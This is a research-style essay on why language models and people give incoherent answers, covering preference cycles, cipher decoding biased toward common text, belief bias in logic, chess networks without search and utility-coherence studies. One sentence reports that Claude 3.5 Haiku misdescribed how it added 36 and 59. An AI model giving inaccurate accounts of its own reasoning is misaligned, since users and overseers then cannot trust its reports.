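A shared mapping cannot produce cycles of preference if it gives each option a single score, whatever the alternative, and always picks the option with the higher score. A network that receives two options together can weigh each one differently depending on the other, which makes cycles possible.

Suppose a model has learned to compare holidays by whichever feature differs most. It prefers Athens to Berlin for the weather, Berlin to Cairo for the shorter flight, and Cairo to Athens for the price. Each rule may be a sensible shortcut, but together they form the traveller's money pump. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone could exploit such a model, just as a trader exploits an incoherent forecaster.

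### Conflicts between settings

Context can change a model's answer to a question even when the question's wording stays the same. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person asking for a forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of these notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. One of the two most harmful notes gave the person's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A rational forecaster might give a hunch some weight, but the resulting probabilities should still be coherent.

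Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt instead of 14 separate ones almost eliminated the model's incoherence. In a single prompt, each answer becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can make later answers agree with earlier ones. A user who asks only one question may get an answer that conflicts with the one the model would have given if it had also considered related questions.

Potash found a sharper conflict in two answers about batteries from two production lines. The question asked what share of the batteries would keep most of their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. In the data, technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from the older line, which did better with it. The correct answer, 60.5%, comes from weighting each line's rate under slow charging by that line's share of all the batteries. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave each rate and share correctly when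 asked for them separately, but it answered the whole question with 67.35%, the rate among batteries that really were charged slowly. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging. These two slips were the only clear failures on this type of question, so they are not evidence of a general habit.

A model can also misdescribe how it reached an answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59.

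A shared mapping would produce such conflicts if different settings triggered different learned rules, as the two openings did in the invented disease example. When the model saw the whole battery question, it may have used a common shortcut and read off the rate among the slowly charged. When it saw the parts, it may have used simple look-ups. But DeepSeek and GLM reasoned at length before answering, so a single quick forward pass can't explain the error. Training can also create such conflicts directly, for example by teaching a model to explain arithmetic the way textbooks do without changing how it adds.

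## Whether brains and networks err for the same reason

Shared, limited mappings could explain many contradictions in language models, and they could also explain why people's errors depend on the questions they have practised. Perhaps people and networks err for the same reason. The argument runs as follows:

1. People and trained networks both have to answer many related queries with limited computation.
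2. Both learn fast mappings from experience and use them to answer.
3. A limited mapping is least accurate on queries that were rare or atypical during learning.
4. People and networks should therefore show the same pattern of error, doing well in familiar contexts and badly in equivalent but unfamiliar ones.

Few would dispute that both brains and networks have limited computation. Networks answer with learned mappings by design. People sometimes do too, as the experiments with officers and photographs suggest, but they can also imagine a few cases or follow a rule, so the argument covers only some of their answers. The claim about rare queries holds because training minimizes average error, to which rare queries add little. It fails for a mapping that has learned a fully general method, like the transformer that could handle any random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs.

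A person and a network should each do worst where their own experience was thin. Their individual mistakes can still differ, because their experience may differ and the argument does not determine which wrong answer either will give.

### Errors that lean towards common answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predict the direction of the errors from the way language models learn. A model that predicts text has to find the most probable output for an input, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

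$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

$P(\text{output})$ is how common the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. It shouldn't matter in a task with one right answer, because $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$ is then zero for every other output. But networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so wrong answers remain possible and common ones have an advantage.

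Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a message ends in "their bjy". A network that decodes imperfectly might treat "bjy" as 100 times more likely if the original word was "owl" than if it was "own". If "own" is 10,000 times more common than "owl" after "their", the network will still favour "own" by 100 to 1.

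To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and made an improbable version of each by substituting unlikely words of the same length and then shuffling the word order. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was a scrambled one, although each letter is decoded the same way in both cases. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

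The wrong answers could be fluent. GPT-4 decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

That message used a shift of 12, which is rare. A shift of 13, which people often use to hide spoilers in online forums, is about 60 times more common in internet text than a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both decoded the common cipher much more accurately than the rare one. GPT-4 was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. Its accuracy on the first calculation rose when the prompt mentioned temperature. Adding a sentence with no useful information also helped, but less.

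Later tests found similar effects. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, decoded 47% of the least probable sentences and 92% of the most probable. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on common cipher shifts and worse on rare ones. Its own method of generating better instructions helped most with the rare shifts. These models are no longer current, so the effect may be smaller in today's best models.

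Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured such preferences by giving three small models random strings of letters and asking which of the 26 alphabet shifts had produced each one. The strings encoded nothing, so all the shifts were equally plausible and any consistent preference had to come from the model.

Their method treats each answer as a fixed preference plus the evidence in the prompt plus noise, all in log-odds. The best estimate of the preference then works out as

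$$\hat{u} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} (y_i - \delta_i)}{m + \tau\sigma^2}$$

Here $y_i$ holds the model's log-odds for each shift on string $i$, relative to one reference shift. The evidence in the string is $\delta_i$, and $m$ is the number of strings. The constant $\tau\sigma^2$ pulls the estimate slightly towards no preference. For random strings $\delta_i$ is zero, so with many strings the estimate is almost a plain average of the $y_i$.

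Each of the three models, from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, had its own pattern of preferences among the shifts. One would expect the patterns to be more alike if they only reflected how common each shift is in internet text, so other features of the models or their training probably matter too. Cheng and colleagues use the estimated prior to summarise the models' behaviour, and do not claim that the models perform Bayesian inference internally.

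### Logic and believable conclusions

Belief bias in logical arguments allows a closer comparison with people. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested several language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, and in a revised version of the study they gave people the same newly written problems. Both people and models judged validity more accurately when it matched the believability of the conclusion. Their most common error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They also tended to get the same problems wrong, and the models were less confident on problems that took people longer.

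In another task, devised by Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. They do better with a familiar rule, such as one requiring passengers who travel abroad to have shown a passport. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules.

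People and models gave different wrong answers, however. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions. Models made this mistake less often but were more likely to choose a card like the F, which can't break the rule. The models' errors also depended on how the researchers scored their answers. The results are therefore stronger evidence that people and models are both sensitive to content than that they reason in the same way.

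Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in newer models with

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}})\Big]$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy on one type of argument and "plausible" means that the conclusion is true. A score of 0 means that plausibility has no effect, and a score of 1 means that it decides every answer. When it answered immediately, Qwen2.5-32B was right on 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones. For invalid arguments the figures were 98% with implausible conclusions and 68% with plausible ones. These differences of 39 and 31 points give a score of 0.35. With a written chain of thought the score fell to 0.10.

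The researchers also looked inside the models for the source of the effect. They averaged a model's internal values over arguments it called valid, subtracted the average over those it called invalid, and did the same for statements it called true and false. The directions of the two differences had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the "true" direction to a model's internal values could make it call an invalid argument valid. Models whose two directions were more alike also had stronger content effects.

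One might expect this from a mapping that uses the same parameters to answer two different questions. But it shows only how the models confuse truth with validity, not why training produced the confusion.

In 2026, an argument's content still influenced small models' judgments of its validity. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition in which systems judged the validity of 960 arguments and lost points if content influenced their answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B, but warns that the competition's scoring formula can penalize accurate systems too heavily when the sample is small.

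### Whether models copied the errors

Lampinen and colleagues give two possible origins for content effects in language models. The models may have copied people's errors from the human-written text they learn from, or they may have adapted to a world of mostly believable statements, as in the amortization account of people's belief bias. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

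In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) traced such biases mainly to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They took pretrained versions of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, trained each on the instruction examples normally used for the other, and measured 32 cognitive biases. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer.

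Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction examples. A standard measure of clustering, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.10 for groups based on pretraining and 0.03 for groups based on instruction examples, so neither grouping was tight. The comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral models gave the same result. The instruction examples are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the biases. These results don't show whether the biases come from copying or adaptation, because both could happen in pretraining.

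Copying human mistakes is a less convincing explanation of the cipher errors. People usually encode and decode such messages with a program, so the training text presumably contains few wrong decodings for a model to imitate. The common sentences that GPT-4 substituted came from human writing, but they were not human mistakes.

Networks that never see human judgements provide a cleaner test. The small network that Dasgupta and colleagues used to explain conservatism and base-rate neglect, for example, learned from generated probability problems. For the vision paper *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025) trained a network on 20,000 artificial striped patterns, with most stripes close to horizontal or vertical, as edges tend to be in natural scenes.

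The network had an encoder that reduced each image to five numbers and a generator that turned five numbers back into an image. A discriminator received images paired with their five numbers and classified each pair as coming from the encoder or the generator. Training adjusted the encoder and generator to make the discriminator misclassify these pairs and to reconstruct the original images accurately.

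When the image was clear, the reconstructed stripes had nearly the right tilt. As Jeon and colleagues added visual noise, their tilt shifted towards horizontal or vertical. People make the same error with faint or degraded patterns.

But when the uncertainty comes from inside the observer, such as after a very brief glimpse or a delay in memory, people's estimates often move away from the common orientations instead. The network's estimates did too when the researchers randomly disturbed its five numbers. It had learned to represent common orientations in finer detail, so a disturbance of a given size changed the tilt less near the horizontal than further away. For example, if a disturbance in one direction changes a tilt of 27° to 22°, an equal disturbance in the other direction might change it to 35°. The average, 28.5°, is further from the horizontal than the true tilt.

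Learning from a skewed distribution can therefore produce human-like errors without human errors to copy. The evidence is limited because Jeon and colleagues tried only one distribution of orientations, added the internal noise themselves, and compared the network with people only qualitatively. Their result also complicates the prediction that errors lean towards common answers. If a learned mapping can err in either direction, researchers have to specify the source of the uncertainty beforehand. Otherwise, the theory can fit any result.

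### Noise, effort and experience

Human errors may have causes other than amortization. Someone who mishears a sentence has good reason to guess a common one, and would do so even if they worked out every answer from scratch. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle, which is a sensible correction of a probable mistake. The formula that predicts GPT-4's cipher errors applies equally to a noisy reasoner that accurately judges which sentences are common, so a bias towards common answers is not by itself evidence of amortization.

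Lack of effort is another possible explanation. Lampinen and colleagues offered 360 people a bonus of 50 pence, on top of a £2.50 payment, for solving the card problem. Neither accuracy nor the effect of content differed significantly from those of an earlier group that received no bonus. The slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, scored above chance with realistic rules but near chance with the others. Haste is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the bonus was small and covered only one task.

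People and models also learn from different experience and face different limits. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, but it doesn't turn over cards and see what happens. A person has a small working memory and gets tired. McCoy and colleagues expect people to be less sensitive than models to how common a task is, because someone who understands a shift cipher can use the same procedure for any shift. They also found that GPT-4's accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers fell from 46% to 17% when the problem spelled out the numbers in alternating capitals. They suspect that people would be less affected, but they did not test people on either task.

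Such differences limit what the argument can predict, but they don't refute it, because it allows people and models to make different mistakes. We can't predict how a network will handle a query just from knowing that the query is rare for people, and it is hard to measure what either has experienced.

### Changing what is common

The explanations predict different results when researchers change the training distribution. Suppose they train identical networks from scratch on three sets of arguments. A logic program has labelled every argument correctly, and half the arguments in each set are valid. In the first set, 90% of the valid arguments and 10% of the invalid ones have believable conclusions. In the second set these proportions are reversed, and in the third set both are 50%.

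Suppose that each network is given an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, and that its imperfect analysis of the form favours "invalid" by 3 to 1. In the first network, the believable conclusion favours "valid" by 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 3 to 1 for the wrong answer. In the network with the proportions reversed, the believable conclusion favours "invalid" by 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 27 to 1 for the right answer. In the network for which believability carried no information, the odds stay at 3 to 1 for the right answer. If a network analysed the form perfectly, believability would make no difference in any of the three cases.

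| Explanation | Expected result of changing the training distribution |
|---|---|
| Limited learned mapping | The error moves with the distribution, even if every training answer is correct. |
| Copied human errors | The error disappears if the training data contain no human errors. |
| Noise that is unrelated to experience | The error stays about the same. |
| Lack of effort (people only) | The error stays about the same but shrinks when people have more reason to try. |

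Dasgupta and colleagues found that changing the query distribution changed people's errors, which favours a learned mapping. Itzhak and colleagues considered a similar test for large language models, pretraining the same model on different bodies of text, but judged it too expensive and swapped the instruction examples instead. Training a network as small as Jeon and colleagues' on mostly diagonal stripes would take little compute, and would show whether it then biases noisy patterns towards the diagonals.

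A noisy reasoner who notices the new distribution could also change their answers. To distinguish this from a learned mapping, researchers could tell some people about the change without letting them practise, and let others practise without telling them. People who calculate each answer afresh could use the information immediately, while people who rely on a learned mapping should adapt mainly through practice.

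## Whether scale removes the inconsistency

Developers have improved language models largely by scaling them up with more parameters, training text and computation. If a model contradicts itself because its mapping is limited, a larger model should do so less. How much less depends on whether the mapping is inaccurate because it has too little capacity, because the training data included too few examples of some queries, or because training failed to find the best parameters.

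### Three causes of the gap

Let $L(\phi)$ be the average error of a mapping with parameters $\phi$ over the whole query distribution, and let $L_0$ be the error that would remain if every query had its own best answer of the permitted form. The amortization gap then splits into three parts:

$$L(\hat\phi) - L_0 = \underbrace{L(\phi^*) - L_0}_{\text{too little capacity}} + \underbrace{L(\phi_n) - L(\phi^*)}_{\text{too few examples}} + \underbrace{L(\hat\phi) - L(\phi_n)}_{\text{imperfect training}}$$

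Here $\phi^*$ has the lowest error on the whole distribution, $\phi_n$ has the lowest error on the $n$ training queries, and $\hat\phi$ is what training finds. Only the third part can be negative, because stopping training early sometimes gives better answers to new queries than fitting the training queries as closely as possible.

Extra parameters directly reduce only the first part. In the invented disease example, limited capacity caused the whole problem, because the two weights had to sum to 1. One more adjustable number would let the system give both the prior and the evidence a weight of 1. It would then answer 17% for either wording of the question, instead of 81% for one and 4% for the other.

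Adding parameters does not supply missing examples, and it can increase the second part, as when Shu and colleagues' larger encoder did worse on new images. Its effect on the third part varies. Developers usually scale up parameters, data and computation together, so when a larger language model improves, it is rarely clear which cause they have reduced.

### Queries that stay rare

Suppose that a system faces a million types of query, and that each type's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common type comes up half as often as the first, and the hundredth comes up a hundredth as often. Words in a large body of text roughly follow this pattern. The sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to one millionth is about 14.39, so after $N$ training queries the expected number of examples of the type with rank $r$ is

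$$\frac{N}{14.39\,r}$$

After ten million training queries, the expected number of training queries per type is below ten for every type beyond about rank 69,500, which is 93% of all types. Types beyond rank $R$ make up about $\ln(10^6/R)/14.39$ of future queries, which is about 19% for $R = 69{,}500$.

With a hundred million training queries, the cutoff moves to about rank 695,000 and the share falls to about 2.5%. But if the number of types also grows tenfold, to ten million, the share rises back to about 17%. More data helps only to the extent that it grows faster than the variety of queries. Variety can grow quickly when people use a model in new ways, because two familiar requests can combine into an unfamiliar one, such as explaining tax law in a limerick.

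This calculation doesn't include the number of parameters, but a larger network might still learn more from the same examples by generalizing from similar types. The transformer that learned random pairings answered its test sequences almost perfectly, though it had probably never seen any of them. The 19% is therefore the share of queries at risk, not a predicted error rate. The threshold of ten examples is also arbitrary.

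### Chess without search

The strongest evidence that scale works comes from chess, where a network has to replace a search. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken Stockfish about 24 years to make one after another.

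The researchers trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given position and move. To play, the network rates each legal move with one forward pass and plays the highest-rated one, without examining the opponent's replies. Memorization can't explain its strength, since nearly every new game soon reaches positions nobody has played before, and only 1.33% of the 10,000 test puzzles began from a position in the training data.

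| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network without search | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. Making it 15 times larger raised its rating by 234 points, but then doubling its size added only 40. It was still 412 points behind the Stockfish setting that produced its training answers, a gap that corresponds to odds of about 11 to 1 in Stockfish's favor. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scale would close this gap.

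Their smaller experiments help to separate the three causes. Networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on data from 10,000 games, but not from 100,000. The researchers normally removed duplicate positions so that common openings did not fill the training data. When they sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, a 9-million-parameter network solved 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% when duplicates were removed. We would expect this drop if common queries crowd out rare ones.

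The training method mattered too. Networks that learned only which move Stockfish ranked best solved 65.7% of the puzzles, while those that learned a value for every move solved 83.3%, though they also had about 30 times as much data. With the number of parameters fixed, increasing the number of layers from 2 to 16 raised the score from 54.7% to 81.3%, but increasing it to 32 brought no further gain.

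#### What the network gets wrong

In 174 games of fast chess against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299. They suggest the gap may arise because the two groups' ratings are not comparable, because people resign lost games while programs play on, and because programs punish mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses "master" instead of "grandmaster" for such networks because "grandmaster" goes further than the evidence.

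Strong players who reviewed the games found that a single tactical blunder decided most of the losses to programs. In one game, the network captured a pawn with its bishop, and White cut off the bishop's retreat by advancing a pawn. In another, it favoured a rook capture and evaluated the position as better for Black. One move later, it evaluated the position as better for White, as Stockfish had all along. The two evaluations contradicted each other, as a language model's answers to related questions can. A search would probably have exposed the conflict, because it evaluates the later position before choosing a move.

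The network's input describes only the current position, so even a larger network can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The researchers added a rule to handle moves that would immediately allow such a draw. In overwhelmingly winning positions, the network may also switch between plans without finishing the game, because many moves fall into the highest of its 128 bands for the chance of winning. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program used Stockfish to choose among them. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from Stockfish's search.

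The smallest network's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rows into unfamiliar starting positions. The pieces move as they do in standard chess, and a search engine would need only the new starting position. Ruoss and colleagues did not run this test on the larger networks, so it doesn't show whether scale would have helped.

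#### Later networks

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a 240-million-parameter network designed for chess. It can recognize some fortresses, defensive set-ups that the stronger side can't break, and in one example it finds the only move that draws. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that this type of network plays better than theirs at a similar size and with less computation, so part of the gap came from their network's design. A 191-million-parameter successor, described in *Chessformer* (2026), has helped Leela Chess Zero finish ahead of Stockfish in elite tournaments, but with search added.

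Size alone has given mixed results even for the original networks. *CHSM8* (2026) rated them again on a different scale, and the 270-million-parameter network scored 2505, below the 136-million one at 2584 but above the 9-million one at 2403.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* describes another problem with networks that learn from an engine's games. The engine searched during those games, so it avoided many bad positions. A network without search makes more mistakes and then has to play on from positions that were rare in its training. A larger network trained on the same games might make fewer mistakes but would still have this problem. The paper's remedy is to train the network further on games it plays against itself without search.

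### Preferences in larger models

Nobody can supply nearly correct preferences for training the way a chess engine can supply nearly correct chess answers, but researchers can still check whether a model's choices agree with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They made 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time, asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, and averaged the answers.

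They fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around its own mean $m$ with its own variance $v$. For a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, the calculation starts from

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

The probability of choosing outcome 1 is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the utilities of two outcomes have means of 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time. Preferences are more coherent when a single list of utilities better predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting.

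This accuracy rose steadily with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for choices made by coin flip. More capable models also had firmer preferences, and the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results.

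These trends make sense if larger models come to give each option a single score, which rules out cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. They could predict an outcome's utility with a linear formula applied to a model's activations while it read that outcome on its own, and the predictions were better for larger models.

Agreement among answers to one type of question is still a weak test. A model that always chose the longer description would also never make cyclic choices, and assigning each option a utility would predict its choices perfectly.

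### Whether the preferences depend on the format

Averaging the two orders of a question also hides a kind of inconsistency. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the model expresses indifference. It always chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and always chose the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, treating "always A" as a tie also made the utilities predict the other choices better. These results support their interpretation, but someone who asks the question only once gets a definite answer that depends on the order.

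Their most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, and again on a five-point scale with one. It favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but chose "no preference" for every pair when that answer was available.

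Khan and colleagues found similar effects in five leading models of the time. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' answers to opinion surveys by more than the typical difference between countries. They conclude that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask for them.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say a model may deny favouring one country when asked outright, and that only many forced choices reveal its implicit values. They also compared GPT-4o's utilities across seven languages, several phrasings and different labels for the options, and found strong agreement. But they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and its smaller version, and every format still required the model to make a choice.

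Both results can be true of the same model. An indifferent chooser would favour no country on average, so the ranking on the four-point scale does reflect some tendency. The tendency may be slight, however, because the method for calculating exchange rates can magnify it when the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues fit $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country. If $a$ is 0.2 for two countries and $b$ differs by 0.46, one life in the favoured country is worth ten in the other, because $0.2 \times \ln 10$ is 0.46. Yet with the variances used above, the model would choose the favoured country only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

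Khan and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, so their results cast more doubt on the interpretation of the utilities than on the trend with capability.

### Tests of the trend itself

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences carry over to new options. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to form a ladder of seven versions. After checks, they kept 100 ladders and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passes on a given ladder and comparison statement if it never chooses a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

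When three sizes of GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, the smallest passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. The middle one also did best when the models reasoned first. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply increase with capability. They suggest that training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, as developers now do, may make the smaller ones more coherent, but say this needs more research.

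The test is strict, since a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. It can also be too easy, because a model that always chose the ladder's statement, whatever its strength, would pass. The scores therefore reflect both coherence and how close the choices were.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) supports the original trend. Across 20 models choosing between questions from the website Quora, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, such as always choosing option A, it was −0.60. On tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, and with 13 models left it could easily be chance. The paper argues for keeping all the models in, since a cycle is a fault whatever causes it. But the weaker correlation without them suggests that some of the improvement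 with scale comes from losing a crude habit rather than from forming a better ordering of outcomes. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) calls the relation between coherence and capability disputed.

### Model size and equivalent questions

Larger models are also more consistent on factual questions, with exceptions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less often when the wording changed, but still changed many. Comparing models from one family isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different companies, though the larger ones may still have been trained differently.

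A weak model can be consistent because it gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of a question. For this reason, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency among models of up to 15 billion parameters, compared with 0.79 among larger models. A small model can therefore become less consistent as it starts to get some versions of a question right.

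In a few tests, larger models did worse. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested whether models' probabilities respect logical relations, such as one fact implying another. Larger Gemma 3 models were less consistent on one test of implication, although the paper warns that this doesn't make them worse reasoners overall. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that watch a robot and score how well it followed an instruction. In two model families, paraphrasing the instruction switched the score between failure and success more often for larger models. Part of the reason may be that the larger models paid more attention to the instruction, since a model that ignored it would give every paraphrase the same score.

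Andrews and Sarkar's betting test also gave mixed results, as GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. None of these tests measures error-incoherence.

Sensitivity to wording may come partly from missing training examples. *RoParQ* (2025) found that models with more parameters were usually more robust to paraphrase, but that gaps remained. Training small models on several phrasings of the same question, which ordinary text rarely contains, made them as consistent as much larger ones, and sometimes more so.

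## Whether reasoning at answer time removes the inconsistency

More training improves the fast guess for every query at once, but a system can also spend extra computation on the query it is answering. Researchers have measured how much accuracy this extra computation recovers in variational autoencoders.

### Correcting a fast guess

Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, took the encoder's answer as a starting point and improved it by search. Let $\lambda$ stand for the numbers that describe an approximate posterior, such as the means and variances of its bell curves. For an observation $d$, the procedure is

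$$\lambda_0 = \mathrm{enc}_\phi(d), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,\nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}(\lambda_k; d)$$

The encoder supplies the guess $\lambda_0$. The gradient $\nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the evidence lower bound rises fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The bound is computed for this query alone, so it makes no difference how rare the query was in training.

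The invented disease example shows the correction at work. The answer there is a single probability $q$ with log-odds $\ell$, and the update becomes

$$\ell_{k+1} = \ell_k + \alpha\, q_k(1-q_k)\,(\ell^* - \ell_k)$$

where $\ell^* = -1.60$ is the sum of the prior and evidence log-odds. The fast mapping answers 81%. With a step size of 4, one correction brings this to 41% and another brings it to 17%, which is right. The mapping's weights are still 0.2 and 0.8, so its first guess about the next such patient will be just as wrong.

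A program that already has $\ell^*$ doesn't need to search. When the exact posterior is infeasible to compute, as with 30 diseases, a program can still estimate the gradient from the prior and the likelihood.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on artificial sequences of five symbols with two hidden causes. Because they knew the process that generated the sequences, they could estimate the lowest possible loss, 19.63 nats. An ordinary encoder reached 21.77, and adding 20 steps of correction lowered this to 20.13, removing about three quarters of the excess. Some of the remaining half a nat is presumably approximation gap, since the answers were still factorized Gaussians. Twenty steps of search from a random starting point reached only 22.33, worse than the ordinary encoder without correction.

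Adding the search only at answer time helped much less. The researchers trained a standard text model on a collection of questions from Yahoo, then ran 40 steps of search for each new text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between, fell from 62.7 to 62.3. A model trained with the search reached 60.4. The standard model had learned to make almost no use of its hidden causes, so inferring them more accurately gained little. For the model trained with the search, running more steps than it had used in training brought no further improvement.

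Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, made the correction itself a learned mapping. Their network receives the current estimate and its gradient, and outputs a better estimate:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = f_\phi\big(\nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}(\lambda_k; d),\ \lambda_k\big)$$

An ordinary encoder is roughly the special case with one step. On MNIST digits, the learned updates reached better answers than standard optimizers, and faster. They also stayed stable over hundreds of steps, although training had used only 16. The models' loss on new data fell from 84.14 to 83.84 nats for the digits, and from 5.823 to 5.64 bits per colour value for photographs. Perplexity on news articles fell from 323 to 285. The decoder trained alongside the new inference network, so these figures reflect the whole model and do not directly measure how much of the gap the method closed.

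In both methods the program can score a candidate answer to this particular query without knowing the right answer, and the best answer of the permitted form gets the best score. The score is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. If the program's model put the share of patients with the disease at 10% when the true figure is 1%, the same corrections would converge smoothly to 69%.

### Search in board games

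The result of a finished board game is undisputed. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used such results to measure how training and search substitute for each other. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board, and varied how many positions each network could search before a move. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This trade-off held until the program searched only a single position.

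Suppose that training a program takes as much computation as the search for a million moves. Ten times the training then adds the equivalent of nine million moves of search, but cuts the search on each move by fourteen fifteenths. The extra training reduces total computation only if the program plays more than about 9.6 million moves. For fewer moves, using more search instead takes less computation.

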